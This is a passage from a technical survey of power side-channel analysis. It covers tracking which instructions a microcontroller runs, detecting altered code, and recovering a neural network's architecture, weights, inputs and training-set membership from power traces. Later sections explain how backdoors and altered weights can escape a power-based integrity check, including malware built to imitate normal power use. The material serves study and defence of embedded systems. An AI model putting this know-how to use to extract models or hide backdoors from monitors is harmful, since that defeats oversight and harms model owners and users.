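A hidden Markov model describes a process that moves through hidden states, each of which produces something measurable. Here the states are positions in the program, and the measurements are successive stretches of the power trace. The model uses both how well each measurement fits each instruction and which instructions can follow one another.

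Eisenbarth and colleagues used such a model with one state for each type of instruction. Liu and colleagues instead used one state for each basic block, a run of instructions that the processor always executes from beginning to end. The program's control-flow graph shows which blocks can follow which. They gave every permitted transition between blocks a weight of 1 and every other transition 0. They did not use the actual frequencies of transitions because these depend on the program's input, which the observer may not know.

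The score of a path through the program is the product of the probabilities of its measurements, or zero if the path contains a forbidden step. In this invented example, the program could have executed either of two blocks:

| Stretch of trace | Block A | Block B |
|---|---|---|
| First | Load, 0.8 | Load, 0.8 |
| Second | Multiply, 0.4 | XOR, 0.5 |
| Third | Add, 0.7 | Store, 0.1 |
| Product | 0.224 | 0.040 |

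Judging each stretch separately would give load, XOR, add, which is not a sequence in this program. The model selects Block A, correcting the second instruction from XOR to multiply.

The number of possible paths grows very quickly with the length of the trace. To avoid checking them all, the Viterbi algorithm keeps only the best path ending in each block at each point in the trace, because a worse path to the same block can never become the better one. Tracking blocks instead of individual instructions cut the algorithm's memory use by about 96% in Liu and colleagues' largest encryption test, which had over 1,400 instructions in 55 blocks.

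They tested the method on an STC89C52, a microcontroller of the widely used 8051 family, running at about 11 MHz. They placed a 46.7-ohm resistor in the supply line and took 1.25 billion samples a second. They counted longer instructions as several single-cycle ones, which gave 152 types, and recorded about 180,000 traces to learn what each type looked like. They kept only frequencies below about 11.4 MHz, where instruction type had the most influence, and then used PCA to reduce each stretch of a trace to ten numbers.

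A classifier that classified instructions one at a time was about 70% accurate. On nine test programs, the earlier model with one state per instruction type also averaged 70%, ranging from 37% on a cruise-control simulation to nearly 100% on a short program that adds up numbers. The model with one state per block averaged 99.94%. It still reached 99.03% without the frequency filter, so most of the gain came from the order of the blocks.

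Liu and colleagues also measured how often the method found an instruction's exact position in the code, not only its type. The average was 98.56%, but only 90.49% for the AES encryption program. Two blocks in that program differed in a single instruction, and when the model confused them, it got the position of every instruction in the block wrong.

The filter helped more when they changed chips. Using what they had learned from one chip, they tracked programs on four others with 99.92% to 99.94% accuracy, compared with 45% to 75% for the earlier method. The filter removes the constant part of the signal, including static power, which differs between chips of the same design. All five chips had the same architecture and similar layouts, so the result provides little evidence about whether the method would transfer to a different processor model.

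### Detecting code that should not be there

A tracker of this kind always reports a permitted path, even if the chip has executed something else. If someone has modified the code, the reported path will look normal but fit the measurements poorly. To detect this, Liu and colleagues recorded the average log probability for each instruction during normal execution and subtracted it from each new value. A score near zero means a normal fit, and a large negative score means a poor one.

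During normal execution of the AES program, the average score was −0.03. Replacing one NOP with an instruction that adds zero does not affect the program's control flow, but the new instruction's average score was −287 over its 16 executions in the recording. Inserting or deleting a single NOP also lowered the scores of the surrounding instructions, because the model no longer tracked the position in the block correctly. Replacing the whole program with another lowered the average over the trace to about −88.

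One instruction in the unmodified program also produced scores far from zero, with an average of −43. The instruction looked up a value in a table using a 16-bit register, while most of the chip's registers hold 8 bits, so its power varied more with the data. An alarm set at −40 would have gone off on the unmodified program. A threshold between −43 and −287 could work better, but Liu and colleagues did not choose one or report how often it would miss a change or raise a false alarm.

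Their test programs also used no peripherals, and they expect accuracy to fall when other parts of the device contribute to the trace. Interrupts are also a problem because a timer or an incoming message can make the processor leave the program at any instruction, which makes every instruction a possible branch. Liu and colleagues suggest recognising the start of an interrupt, cutting its section out of the trace and joining the remaining pieces.

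A simpler method correlates the new trace with a reference trace of the whole program. This requires the program to follow the same path each time, and many embedded programs do not, because they respond to a changing environment.

WattsUpDoc, a 2013 detector of malware on medical devices, worked at a much coarser scale. According to Liu and colleagues, it divided the trace into five-second sections and classified each as normal or abnormal from statistics such as its mean and variance. Malware running in the background can change these statistics. If it raises a chip's current from 3 to 3.3 milliamperes for a tenth of the time, the mean rises by 1%. This method could not detect one added instruction, since a 10 MHz chip goes through 50 million clock cycles in five seconds.

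### Malware that imitates normal power consumption

An attacker who knows about the monitor can try to write code that looks normal to it. Liu and colleagues estimated the chance of success for an attacker who reuses blocks already in the program but runs them in the wrong order. Let the program have m blocks of n instructions each, with v permitted successors to every block, and let the monitor be able to distinguish b groups of instructions. If the instructions are random and independent, the probability that some forbidden block looks the same as a permitted one is less than

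v(m − v) / bⁿ

They put b at roughly 100 for their chip. For a program with a million blocks of seven instructions, the probability is at most 0.25% for any value of v.

This estimate does not cover attackers who write their own code, because they can choose instructions that the monitor confuses with others. Han and colleagues, whose work Sanjaya and colleagues review, did this on ARM Cortex-M microcontrollers. They built a substitute for the monitor and split their malicious code into small pieces that could run at different points in the program. They then searched for the insertion points where the substitute's confidence score for normal behavior was highest. The malware still worked, and they tested it against several kinds of monitor, including hidden Markov models. They concluded that such monitors are less secure than people commonly assume, and recommended examining several clock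 cycles together and combining power with electromagnetic measurements.

High accuracy on ordinary programs is therefore weak evidence of security, because an attacker needs only a few instructions that the monitor misidentifies and can use them repeatedly.

### Newer processors and impedance

Recent work has turned to neural networks and more complicated chips. Sanjaya and colleagues report that Narimani and colleagues used a convolutional network to recognise 98.21% of instructions in real code on an 8-bit AVR microcontroller. Krishnankutty, Li and colleagues studied pipelined processors whose instructions take several cycles. They first had to find where each instruction began and ended, and improved recognition by measuring at several of the chip's power pins. *A Deep-Learning Approach to Side-Channel Based CPU Disassembly at Design Time* used simulated traces so designers could test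 a processor before manufacturing it.

An observer can sometimes recognise instructions without an oscilloscope. Sanjaya and colleagues report that Glamočanin and colleagues did so with voltage sensors built into an FPGA shared with the target processor. On Intel processors, Lipp and colleagues could distinguish some instructions with the chip's energy counter, which software can read. The counter updates too slowly to follow a program one instruction at a time, so they relied on statistics from repeated measurements.

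Recovering instructions from larger chips remains difficult because these chips do many things at once. *Side-channel disassembly on a system-on-chip* notes that researchers have recognised broad patterns on them, such as encryption routines, but calls recovering instructions precisely an open question.

In *Impedance Leakage Vulnerability and its Utilization in Reverse-engineering Embedded Software*, Awal and Rahman (2023) measured impedance instead of power. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current. It changes as a program runs because a transistor has a much higher impedance when it is off than when it conducts. They calculated that a two-input NAND gate has a different impedance for each of its four input combinations, although three of them produce the same output.

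They measured impedance by connecting a vector network analyser to the 3.3-volt pins of two boards, so they did not have to insert a resistor into the supply. They identified instructions with 96.1% accuracy on an ATmega328P microcontroller and 92.6% on a simple processor they built on an FPGA. The second processor had only 12 types of instruction, so a random guess would be right about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the 152 types on Liu and colleagues' chip. The percentages therefore do not show whether impedance reveals more than power does.

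### The same instructions with different constants

Control-flow analysis cannot distinguish between two programs that execute the same instructions in the same order but use different constants. For example, it cannot detect a change in the neuron program's third weight from 3 to 5.

A more accurate tracker would not help, because the two programs run the same sequence of instruction types. Liu and colleagues learned each instruction's power consumption from recordings with random data, so their model treats the effect of the data as noise. It would output the same path for both weights, and both scores would be close to zero.

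Neural network programs usually keep their weights in separate tables in memory, and the same loop of instructions reads whatever the tables contain. Someone could replace every weight in a layer without changing any instructions, and any difference in the trace would then have to come from the data. However, a new weight could change which branch the program takes, as −3 does in the neuron program. Some compilers also write constants into the instructions themselves, so a method that recovers an instruction's individual bits could detect a changed weight.

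## What a trace reveals about a running neural network

A neural network program repeats a few operations many times. Their order and number form patterns in the power trace that show how many layers the network has and their types and sizes. The weights and the input mostly affect the height of the peaks, and recovering these values usually takes statistical analysis. In some programs, the weights and the input also affect the timing, which is easier to read.

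### Layers and their sizes

When a microcontroller computes a fully connected layer with 64 inputs and 10 outputs, it performs 64 multiply-accumulates and then one activation function for each output. An analyst who can recognise both operations in the trace can count them to find the layer's size. The number of multiply-accumulates before each activation function gives the number of inputs, and the number of activation functions gives the number of outputs. The analyst can check the output count against the next layer, which should have ten inputs.

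Batina and colleagues used simple power analysis to work out the architecture of networks running on an 8-bit AVR and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3 microcontroller. They identified the activation functions by their timing. ReLU needs only a comparison, but the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), needs an exponentiation and a division, and the time these take depends on x. Their 2018 preprint presents the work as power analysis. The version they published in 2019 used timing and electromagnetic measurements, as Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay note in *AI Attacks AI* (2025).

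Gupta and colleagues attacked a harder target, NVDLA, an open-source parallel neural network accelerator that NVIDIA includes in its Jetson Xavier boards. They loaded its smallest configuration onto an FPGA, where it ran at 50 MHz next to a processor running Linux. The accelerator overlaps multiplication, accumulation and bias addition, and background tasks in Linux added noise.

Researchers first recorded a complete run of LeNet, a small network for recognising handwritten digits. At 2 million samples a second, the trace had three tall peaks, each from the multiply-accumulates of a convolutional or fully connected layer. They used these peaks to decide where to look more closely, at 2 billion samples a second. Their oscilloscope could not store a whole run at that rate, so they repeated the run and recorded a later piece each time. Pooling layers, which shrink an image by combining neighbouring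 pixels, became clear only after they filtered out frequencies below 35 MHz and above 100 MHz.

The detailed traces differed in several ways:

- A convolutional layer produced separate, evenly spaced peaks. A fully connected layer produced a continuous run of fine peaks, and a pooling layer a much weaker signal.
- A layer with 3×3 kernels, the small grids of weights that slide across the image, finished sooner than one with 5×5 kernels, which in turn finished sooner than one with 7×7 kernels.
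- The accelerator can apply up to eight kernels at once, and the amplitude rose with the number in use.
- A layer with 20 kernels ran in batches of 8, 8 and 4, so it took about three times as long as a layer with one kernel.

An analyst can therefore count the batches from the timing and estimate the size of the last batch from its amplitude. Gupta and colleagues trained neural networks to do this automatically and report more than 95% accuracy for LeNet. They considered only the three most common kernel sizes, so this accuracy may not hold for networks with unusual designs. They did not try to recover weights or inputs.

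### When timing depends on the data

Some programs take longer on some values than others, so an attacker can learn about the data from timing, without measuring small differences in power. Maji and colleagues found such programs on the ATmega328P, an ARM Cortex-M0+ and a custom RISC-V chip. On all three, the ReLU function took a different number of clock cycles for positive and negative totals. None of the chips had floating-point hardware, and the software used instead multiplied some numbers faster than others. Programs that skip multiplications by zero to save energy also reveal which inputs are zero.

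An attacker can recover integer weights from the ReLU's timing alone. The attacker sets all but one of a neuron's inputs to 0, then raises the remaining input from 0 towards 255 until the timing changes, which shows that the neuron's total has crossed zero. In an example from Maji and colleagues, the weights are whole numbers from −8 to 7 and the bias is 108. A weight of −3 makes the total 108 − 3x, which reaches zero when x is 36. Weights of −1, −6, −7 and −8 cross at 108, 18, 16 and 14. The attacker does not know the bias in advance but can infer it, because only 108 fits all of these crossings.

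Positive weights never produce a crossing here, because the total starts above zero and rises. The attacker therefore takes an input whose weight is known to be −1, sets that input to 200, which lowers the starting total to −92, and tries again. The total now crosses zero at an input value of 46 if the unknown weight is 2, and at 19 if it is 5.

Recovering floating-point weights takes an extra step. A computer stores each one as a sign, an exponent and a mantissa between 1 and 2, which is multiplied by a power of two. On the ATmega328P, multiplication time depends only on the two mantissas. Maji and colleagues measured it for 128 possible weight mantissas and 128 input mantissas, and no two weight mantissas had the same set of times. An attacker can therefore identify a weight's mantissa by matching its times to these measurements, then work out the exponent and sign from zero crossings.

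Maji and colleagues tested their attacks on a two-layer network that recognises digits. They recovered the integer and binary versions of the network exactly, and every weight and bias of the floating-point version to within 1%. The attacker must be able to choose the inputs and recognise each operation in the trace. The attacks fail if each operation takes the same time regardless of its data, but they warn that statistical attacks may still work.

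### Recovering weights by correlation

Correlation power analysis can recover a network's weights as well as cryptographic keys. The multiply-accumulate is a suitable target because it combines an unknown weight with an input that the attacker knows. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) studies models prepared with OpenVINO, an open-source toolkit for running networks, mainly on Intel chips. Their weights are 8-bit, so each has only 256 possible values. The attacker multiplies each possible value by the known inputs, predicts the power from the products (for example, from their Hamming weights), and keeps the value whose predictions correlate best with the recordings.

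The attacker finds the bias the same way, from the addition that follows. With the weights and biases of one layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the known inputs for attacking the next layer. The program handles each weight at a different moment, so the attacker can recover all the weights from one set of full-length traces.

A 32-bit floating-point weight has about four billion possible values, so the attacker has to approximate it. Batina and colleagues could estimate one operand of a multiplication to within 0.01 when the other was known.

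### How weights differ from keys

An S-box turns similar keys into very different outputs. Multiplication does not, so some wrong weights predict almost the same power as the right one. Suppose an imaginary chip multiplies an input by a secret weight of 3 and puts the product in a 16-bit register. The voltage is 20 millivolts plus 5 for each 1 in the product, with no noise. The table shows the Hamming weights that four guesses predict:

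| Input | Reading (mV) | Guess 3 | Guess 6 | Guess 5 | Guess −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 15 |
| 4 | 30 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| 5 | 40 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| 7 | 35 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | −0.56 |

Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left and leaves the number of 1s unchanged. A guess of 6 for a weight therefore fits the traces as well as a guess of 3, and recording more traces won't separate them. The attacker can instead look at the next step, where the program adds the product to the running sum, because 3x and 6x usually give sums with different numbers of 1s.

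The negative of the right weight can also rank above other wrong guesses, because Jap and colleagues rank guesses by the size of the correlation and ignore its sign. Processors usually store a negative number by flipping every bit of the positive number and adding 1, so negating a product with many 1s gives one with few. If the right weight is 3, a guess of −3 therefore gives a fairly strong negative correlation.

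Zero crossings reveal only the ratios between a neuron's weights and bias, so the recovered values can all be wrong by the same factor. In Maji and colleagues' floating-point example, they were all four times too large, which makes the neuron's output four times too large as well. If the same factor applies throughout a layer, the network's largest final output is still the largest, so the network picks the same category.

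An error in a single weight carries forward. If attackers mistake a 3 for a 6, they will calculate that neuron's output incorrectly for most inputs. Every weight in the next layer that multiplies this output then becomes harder to find, because the attackers no longer know the true input. The number of weights adds to the difficulty. GoogleNet v1, the image classifier that Jap and colleagues chose, has about 6.8 million parameters, so an attack that recovered 99.9% of them correctly would still get about 6,800 wrong.

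On the other hand, a key with one wrong bit is useless, while a network with many slightly wrong weights may work well. Jap and colleagues tested this in a simulation. They gave each bit of the product its own effect on the power, added random noise, and generated 100,000 traces for each attack. The original network chose the right category for 62.36% of images:

| Differences between bits | Attacker's power model | Weights correct | Biases correct | Accuracy of rebuilt network |
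|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Hamming weight | 80.7% | 29.6% | 61.36% |
| Large | Hamming weight | 33.5% | 7.6% | 0.10% |
| Large | Exact effect of each bit | 46.7% | 100% | 59.29% |

In the first case, about a fifth of the weights and most of the biases were wrong, but the network lost only one percentage point of accuracy. The biases were off by an average of 0.19. In the second case, they were off by about 26,000, and the network did no better than picking one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories at random. In the third case, the attack recovered fewer weights than in the first, even though an attacker who knows the exact effect of each bit should recover more. Jap and colleagues do not explain this result.

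The noise in the simulation had a standard deviation of about 0.7 times the average effect of one bit, which is between the ratios for Mooney's microcontroller (about 0.3) and Messerges and colleagues' smart card (about 1.2). A real attacker would also have to find and align millions of multiplications, often on a chip that performs several at once. The simulation shows that a network can tolerate imperfect recovery, but it is weak evidence that anyone could extract a network of this size from a real device.

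### Recovering the input

An attacker may want the input, such as a medical image, instead of the model. In 2018, Wei and colleagues targeted the input to an accelerator on a Spartan-6 FPGA by attacking the first convolutional layer, where the chip slides a kernel across the image and calculates one position per clock cycle. If the pixels under the kernel are the same as in the previous cycle, few bits flip and the chip draws little power. Low-power cycles therefore correspond to the plain background, and the remaining cycles show the outline of the object.

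The test reconstructed the outlines of 500 handwritten digits, using one trace for each. A separate classifier, which was 99.2% accurate on the original images, recognised 81.6% of the outlines when the accelerator used a 3×3 kernel and 64.6% when it used a 5×5 kernel. A larger kernel touches the edge of the digit from further away, so the outline is thicker and a 1 can look like an 8. The method also needs a plain background, which these images have but most photographs don't.

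An attacker who can first run known images on the accelerator can also recover shades of grey. Wei and colleagues recorded 300 images with nine kernels. For each kernel position, they stored the nine power readings with the 12 pixels that affect them (the nine under the kernel and the three that have just left it). To reconstruct a new image, they looked up pixel combinations with similar readings and kept those that agreed where neighbouring positions overlapped. The best recognition accuracy was 89%.

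Batina and colleagues recovered a neural network's inputs from a single trace. They used correlation power analysis with the usual roles reversed, guessing the input when the weights were already known. A first layer with 300 neurons multiplies each input by 300 different weights, so one trace contains 300 readings that depend on that input. By Fisher's formula, 300 readings are enough to distinguish the right value from a wrong one if the true correlation is about 0.3.

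Maji and colleagues again relied on timing. On the ATmega328P, they recovered each pixel's exponent from the time taken to convert it to floating point, and its mantissa from the multiplications that followed, which let them reconstruct photographs exactly. This attack was difficult on the other two chips, where the conversion took constant or nearly constant time. They also attacked a program that divides each pixel by 255 before inference. The division routine performs a subtraction for every 1 in the result, which produces a double peak in the power trace, so they could read the result one bit at a time, much as an attacker reads an RSA key.

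### Telling whether an input was in the training data

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Membership can itself be sensitive, for example if every record came from a patient with the same disease. Attackers usually rely on the model's output, because models tend to be more accurate and more confident on examples they were trained on. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (Sanjaya and Mishra, 2026) uses only the power trace.

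Researchers ran image classifiers on two microcontrollers, a 32-bit STM32F3 and an 8-bit XMEGA, and averaged five power traces for each image. To learn how power use differs between images a model was trained on and other images, they trained four "shadow" models with the same architecture on similar data. They recorded 16,000 averaged traces from the shadow models, half of them for training images, and trained a classifier to tell the two halves apart. The attacker therefore needs an identical chip and must know the network's architecture and the image's correct label.

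The main measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen training image a higher score than a randomly chosen new one. Random guessing gives 0.5. For fully connected networks on the STM32F3, ROC-AUC ranged from 0.62 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 0.91 on CINIC10, a set of small photographs. An attack that used the CINIC10 model's full output probabilities reached 0.94.

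The CINIC10 result depends heavily on a model that generalizes poorly. Sanjaya and Mishra trained it on only 2,000 images, and it correctly classified 94% of those but only 19% of new ones. A trace that reveals whether the model was right is therefore strong evidence of whether an image was in the training set. When they used only correctly classified images, the score fell from 0.91 to 0.69. On MNIST, the score was 0.79 for a model trained on 200 images and 0.57 for one trained on 5,000. The attack is a weaker threat to models that perform about as well on new data as on their training data.

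Most of the signal came from the end of inference, where the program compares the final outputs to find the largest. That step alone gave a score of 0.87 on CINIC10. A classifier trained on the traces also identified the model's predicted category 62% of the time, compared with 11% for always guessing the most common one.

### The Anderson–Darling leakage test

A t-test can miss a difference between two sets of traces if their averages match. Mikulec and colleagues proposed using the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the two distributions as a whole. At each moment in the trace, the analyst takes n readings from each set, puts all 2n in order from lowest to highest, and calculates

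A² = Σ (2Mᵢ − i)² / (i(2n − i))

The sum runs over i from 1 to 2n − 1, and Mᵢ is how many of the i lowest readings belong to the first set. If both sets have the same distribution, about half of the i lowest readings should come from each, so 2Mᵢ − i stays close to zero. The denominator is smallest at the two ends of the list, which makes the test sensitive to differences among the lowest and highest readings.

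Suppose set A contains readings of 28, 29, 31 and 32 millivolts and set B contains 19, 21, 39 and 41. Both average 30, so t is zero. From lowest to highest, the readings come from B, B, A, A, A, A, B and B, which gives an A² of 1.09. That is close to the average of about 1 for large sets with the same distribution. But with 50 readings in each set and the same pattern, t stays at zero while A² rises to about 12.5, which exceeds Mikulec and colleagues' threshold of 11.18. They calculated that this threshold has the same false-alarm rate at each point as the usual threshold of 4.5 for t.

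They tried both tests on a SAM4S microcontroller, which has an ARM Cortex-M4 core. It computed one neuron of a digit classifier, with 784 inputs and floating-point weights. As a defence, the program randomly reordered the 784 multiply-accumulates on every run, so a given weight was rarely used at the same moment in different runs. The two sets, of 25,000 traces each, used the same model and differed only in the value of the first input. The experiment therefore tested whether the data leaked, not whether traces can distinguish two networks.

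In four versions of the experiment, A² stayed above its threshold from about 20,000 traces per set onwards, while t generally stayed near its own. In the one version shown in detail, A² crossed its threshold at three of the 108,300 samples and t never crossed its own. Three is not many, since chance alone would produce 0.7 crossings on average in a trace of that length.

A follow-up attack by Mikulec and colleagues provides better evidence. They took the two strongest peaks from each test, multiplied the readings at those points, and correlated the results with predictions for 10,000 possible values of the first weight. With up to 50,000 traces, the attack ranked the correct exponent first when it used the peaks from the Anderson–Darling test, but not when it used those from the t-test. The exponent gives the size of the weight to within a factor of two, but not its sign or remaining digits.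 The attack also assumed that the weight was between −0.5 and 0.5. The candidates in that range have only 14 different exponents, so a random guess would be right about 7% of the time.

### Changes to weights and changes to code

If the architecture and code stay the same, changing a weight normally changes only the data flow, so the trace keeps its length and layout. The power consumption changes at the points in the trace where the program fetches the weight, multiplies by it, and handles results that depend on it.

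Changing a layer or the code changes both the control flow and the data. An extra neuron adds another group of multiply-accumulates, a larger kernel makes a convolution last longer, and replacing ReLU with a sigmoid adds an exponentiation and a division.

The exceptions are programs whose timing depends on their data. In the binary networks that Maji and colleagues tested, every weight is 1 or −1, and the program takes extra cycles to negate the input when the weight is −1. Changing one weight from 1 to −1 therefore delays every later operation.

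## Why a changed model should change the trace, and when it does not

A power check of a neural network compares new traces with a reference and treats a clear difference as a sign that someone has altered the model. The argument for it has four premises:

1. Any change to a model alters the data flow or the control flow on the input used for the check.
2. Altered data or control flow alters the power consumption.
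3. The alteration exceeds benign variation, the differences between traces of the same unmodified model.
4. The reference came from the intended model.

If all four premises hold, the checker can detect the change. Paul and Zuzak state the first premise without exceptions, writing that any modification "will alter either the data or control flow of the processor". Most modifications do, but each of the four premises can fail, and an attacker could deliberately cause some of these failures.

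### Weights that meet a zero input

If the third input to the five-line neuron program is 0, changing the third weight from 3 to 5 has no effect on the result, because both products are 0. ReLU produces many zeros, so such inputs are common inside a network.

The processor still has to fetch the weight, and a changed weight can alter the power drawn during the fetch. *Rosita* (2019), a study of leakage in encryption software, ran short instruction sequences on an ARM Cortex-M0 microcontroller, 10,000 times each with random data, and correlated the power with the Hamming distance between pairs of values that the chip handled. Every time the chip loaded or stored a value, the power depended on the Hamming distance between that value and the last one to cross the memory bus, whatever registers and addresses the program used. *aLEAKator* (2025), which describes a leakage simulator, reports similar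 transition leakage between successive loads on the Cortex-M4, the core in Paul and Zuzak's chip.

The Cortex-M0 also moves 32 bits at a time, even when the program loads only one byte. Four 8-bit weights fit into 32 bits, so a changed weight can affect power consumption when the program loads any of the other three weights in the same 32 bits.

Maji and colleagues explain that programs that skip multiplications by zero don't fetch the weight when the input is 0. On an 8-bit chip, which moves one byte at a time, changing that weight would then alter neither the data flow nor the control flow, so the first premise fails. On a 32-bit chip, the changed byte might still cross the bus when the program fetches a neighbouring byte.

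Larger processors skip zeros too. *FeatureBleed* (2026) found that inference time depended on the number of zeros among a network's intermediate values, both on AMX, the matrix unit in some Intel processors, and on NVIDIA's A100 GPU. A processor that skips a multiplication may still perform the fetch. If a changed weight alters how many intermediate values are zero, the run time changes as well, which makes the change easier to see.

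### Changes behind an inactive neuron

ReLU can also stop a change from spreading. With its original inputs and a third weight of −3, the neuron program computes a total of −2 and returns 0. If the weight changes to −5, the total falls to −4 and the program still returns 0. The power may differ while the chip computes this neuron, but every later layer receives the same numbers.

Rounding has a similar effect. If a program divides each total by 64 and rounds down to get back to 8 bits, totals of 130 and 134 both become 2.

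He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, met this problem in a check that uses a model's outputs instead of its power. A customer with a correct copy of the model sends test inputs to a cloud provider and compares the answers. Let a be the output of one neuron, w the weight that carries it to a neuron in the next layer, and u that second neuron's total. The effect of w on the network's output f is

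∂f/∂w = ∂f/∂u × a

When the first neuron is inactive, a is 0 and changing w does not change the output. He and colleagues therefore use several inputs. They start with a pool of candidates adjusted to make the output as sensitive as possible to the weights. They pick the candidate that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly add the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered. With fewer than ten inputs, they detected more than 99% of the alterations they tested.

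A power checker could choose inputs in the same way, but would need access to the model's internals and a separate reference for each input. Paul and Zuzak, whose user lacks this access, pick one input at random and consider the choice unimportant as long as the input stays the same. That seems too strong, because the effect of a changed weight may last only a few clock cycles with one input but spread through the rest of the network with another.

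Power traces can reveal changes to a model that its outputs don't. A backdoored model gives wrong answers when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses in a photograph of a face, and normal answers otherwise. A customer who doesn't know the trigger may see nothing wrong in the outputs. But the model's weights and intermediate values have changed, and the trace depends on them, so it can differ from the original model's trace even when the answer is the same.

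### Code that the test input never reaches

Suppose someone changes the fourth line of the neuron program so that it replaces a negative total with 100 instead of 0. On the original inputs and weights the total is 4, so the processor skips the assignment in both versions and executes the same instructions on the same data. The altered program is badly wrong for inputs that make the total negative, but even a perfectly precise measurement of this run might not reveal the change. The trace might differ only if a pipelined processor fetches the altered instruction before it resolves the branch.

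This attacker used a condition that was already in the program. Adding a new condition leaves more evidence, because the program has to test every input for it. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks*, built a backdoor out of extra operations instead of altered weights. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Apply an exponential function to the image that gives white pixels large values and most others small ones.
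2. Replace each value with the smallest in the 3×3 region around it, so that only solid white blocks remain.
3. Keep the largest of the three colour values at each position.
4. Shrink the result and add it to the network's intermediate values.

When an image contains a white block, the detector adds a large number that disrupts the classification. Otherwise, it ideally adds 0 and leaves the network's output unchanged. A more reliable version detects a small checkerboard instead. A network with this version correctly classified 80.2% of ordinary test images but 10.0% of images with the checkerboard, which is no better than chance for ten categories.

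The backdoor's detector runs on every image, including those without a trigger. On a microcontroller, its extra exponentials and comparisons would lengthen the trace and delay whatever follows. The backdoor should therefore be easy to find from power if the reference came from a clean network, even though it is hard to find from ordinary outputs. This is a prediction, because Bober-Irizar and colleagues did not measure power.

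### Different values with similar power

The second premise almost always holds for extra instructions, because they take time. It can fail for altered data, because two different values can flip the same number of bits.

Take a weight of 35 and two possible replacements, 37 and −93. The input is 7, and the imaginary chip puts the product in a 16-bit register, where it draws 20 millivolts plus 5 for each 1:

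| Weight | Binary | 1s in the weight | Product with 7 | 1s in the product | Reading for the product (mV) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 00100011 | 3 | 245 | 6 | 50 |
| 37 | 00100101 | 3 | 259 | 3 | 35 |
| −93 | 10100011 | 4 | −651 | 12 | 80 |

Fetching a weight of 35 or 37 over a bus that the chip precharges to 0 flips three wires in both cases, so the fetch leaves the same trace. When the weights are multiplied, one product has three more 1s in binary than the other, so their readings differ by 15 millivolts.

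Without precharging, the outcome depends on the previous value on the bus. The two weights differ only in a pair of neighbouring bits, which are 01 in 35 and 10 in 37. Both weights flip the same number of wires if the previous value had 00 or 11 there, but one flips two more than the other if it had 01 or 10. Each case covers half of all byte values. The same is true of the next value, so with random data the two weights flip the same number of wires on both transfers about a quarter of the time.

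Whether the trace changes also depends on the input. Multiplying by 1, 2 or 4 only shifts a weight's binary digits, so weights of 35 and 37 both give products with three 1s. Adding these products to the running sum may still give results with different numbers of 1s. If the running sum is 1 and the input is 1, the new sum is 36 or 38, which have two and three 1s respectively.

Real wires also differ slightly from one another. On the Cortex-M0, *Rosita* found that overwriting a register leaks a weighted Hamming distance, in which some bits can count more than others. Suppose the two bits that distinguish 35 from 37 differ by 0.5 millivolts in their effect on the reading. With the 1.63 millivolts of noise on Mooney's microcontroller, a t-test would need about 430 traces in each set to reach 4.5. Equal Hamming weights therefore usually make the difference between traces smaller without removing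 it. To hide a changed model weight completely, an attacker would have to match the power of the fetch, the product, the sum and everything that depends on them.

Replacing 35 with −93 flips only the top bit, so the fetch over the precharged bus differs by one wire. Flipping the lowest bit instead, which turns 35 into 34, would also change the fetch by one wire. But in the multiplication, flipping the top bit changes the product by 896, compared with 7 for the lowest bit.

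The exponent bits have the largest effect on a floating-point weight's value. Flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, and multiplying that by 7 gives a number too large for the 32-bit format. In *The Weight of a Bit*, Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026) used electromagnetic pulses to corrupt the stored weights of four image classifiers. The floating-point versions lost almost all their accuracy after a single injection, while an 8-bit version of the largest classifier, VGG-11, still ranked the right category first for about 70% of images. Wrecking a model therefore tends to involve large differences in the arithmetic, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden has a reason to prefer smaller ones.

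### How a small change grows

The third premise is about size, and the structure of a network often helps the checker because the program reuses weights. A 3×3 kernel fits into 900 positions on a 32×32 image, so the program uses each kernel weight 900 times in one inference. If every use gives equal and independent evidence of a changed weight, combining them separates the two models √900, or 30, times as well as a single use. If half the pixels are 0 and contribute nothing, the factor falls to about 21. The program uses each weight in a fully connected layer only once per inference.

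The change then moves into the next layer, because all 900 outputs of the altered kernel may differ. If the next layer has 16 kernels of the same size, each is applied at 784 positions and uses nine of these outputs at every position. Altering one weight can therefore change the inputs to 112,896 multiplications. *Entropy-Based Modeling for Estimating Soft Errors Impact on Binarized Neural Network Inference* (2020) describes how hardware errors in weights spread to later layers in this way, and Paul and Zuzak found that even a single flipped bit in a convolutional layer became easier to detect further into the network.

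A changed weight also stays in memory. *Enhancing Neural Network Robustness Against Fault Injection Through Non-linear Weight Transformations* (2024) notes that a network reuses its weights for every input, which makes errors in them more serious than errors in temporary values. This helps a checker because the difference recurs in every trace, so averaging the traces makes it easier to detect.

But a change does not always grow as it passes through the network. A change in the last layer has no later layers to spread into, and inactive neurons and rounding can absorb a change in an earlier one. Paul and Zuzak suggest monitoring only the final layer, because an alteration has to reach it to affect the output. A backdoor, however, only has to affect the final layer when the trigger is present. If the test input leaves the backdoor's neurons inactive, a checker who monitors only the final layer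 could miss it, but recording the earlier layers might reveal the altered weights as the chip fetches them.

### Benign variation

Averaging deals with random electrical noise, but not with slower changes in the chip, its surroundings or the measuring equipment.

Temperature can add noise to power traces and affect the sensors that record them. *Securing Cloud FPGAs Against Power Side-Channel Attacks* (2023) reports that an FPGA board heated up when left on for a long time, which added noise and increased the number of traces needed to recover an AES key. When a fan kept the chip below 30°C, the researchers recovered the whole key within 6,000 traces. *Temperature Impact on Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on Shared FPGAs* found that the temperature of voltage sensors built into the FPGA affects the traces they record.

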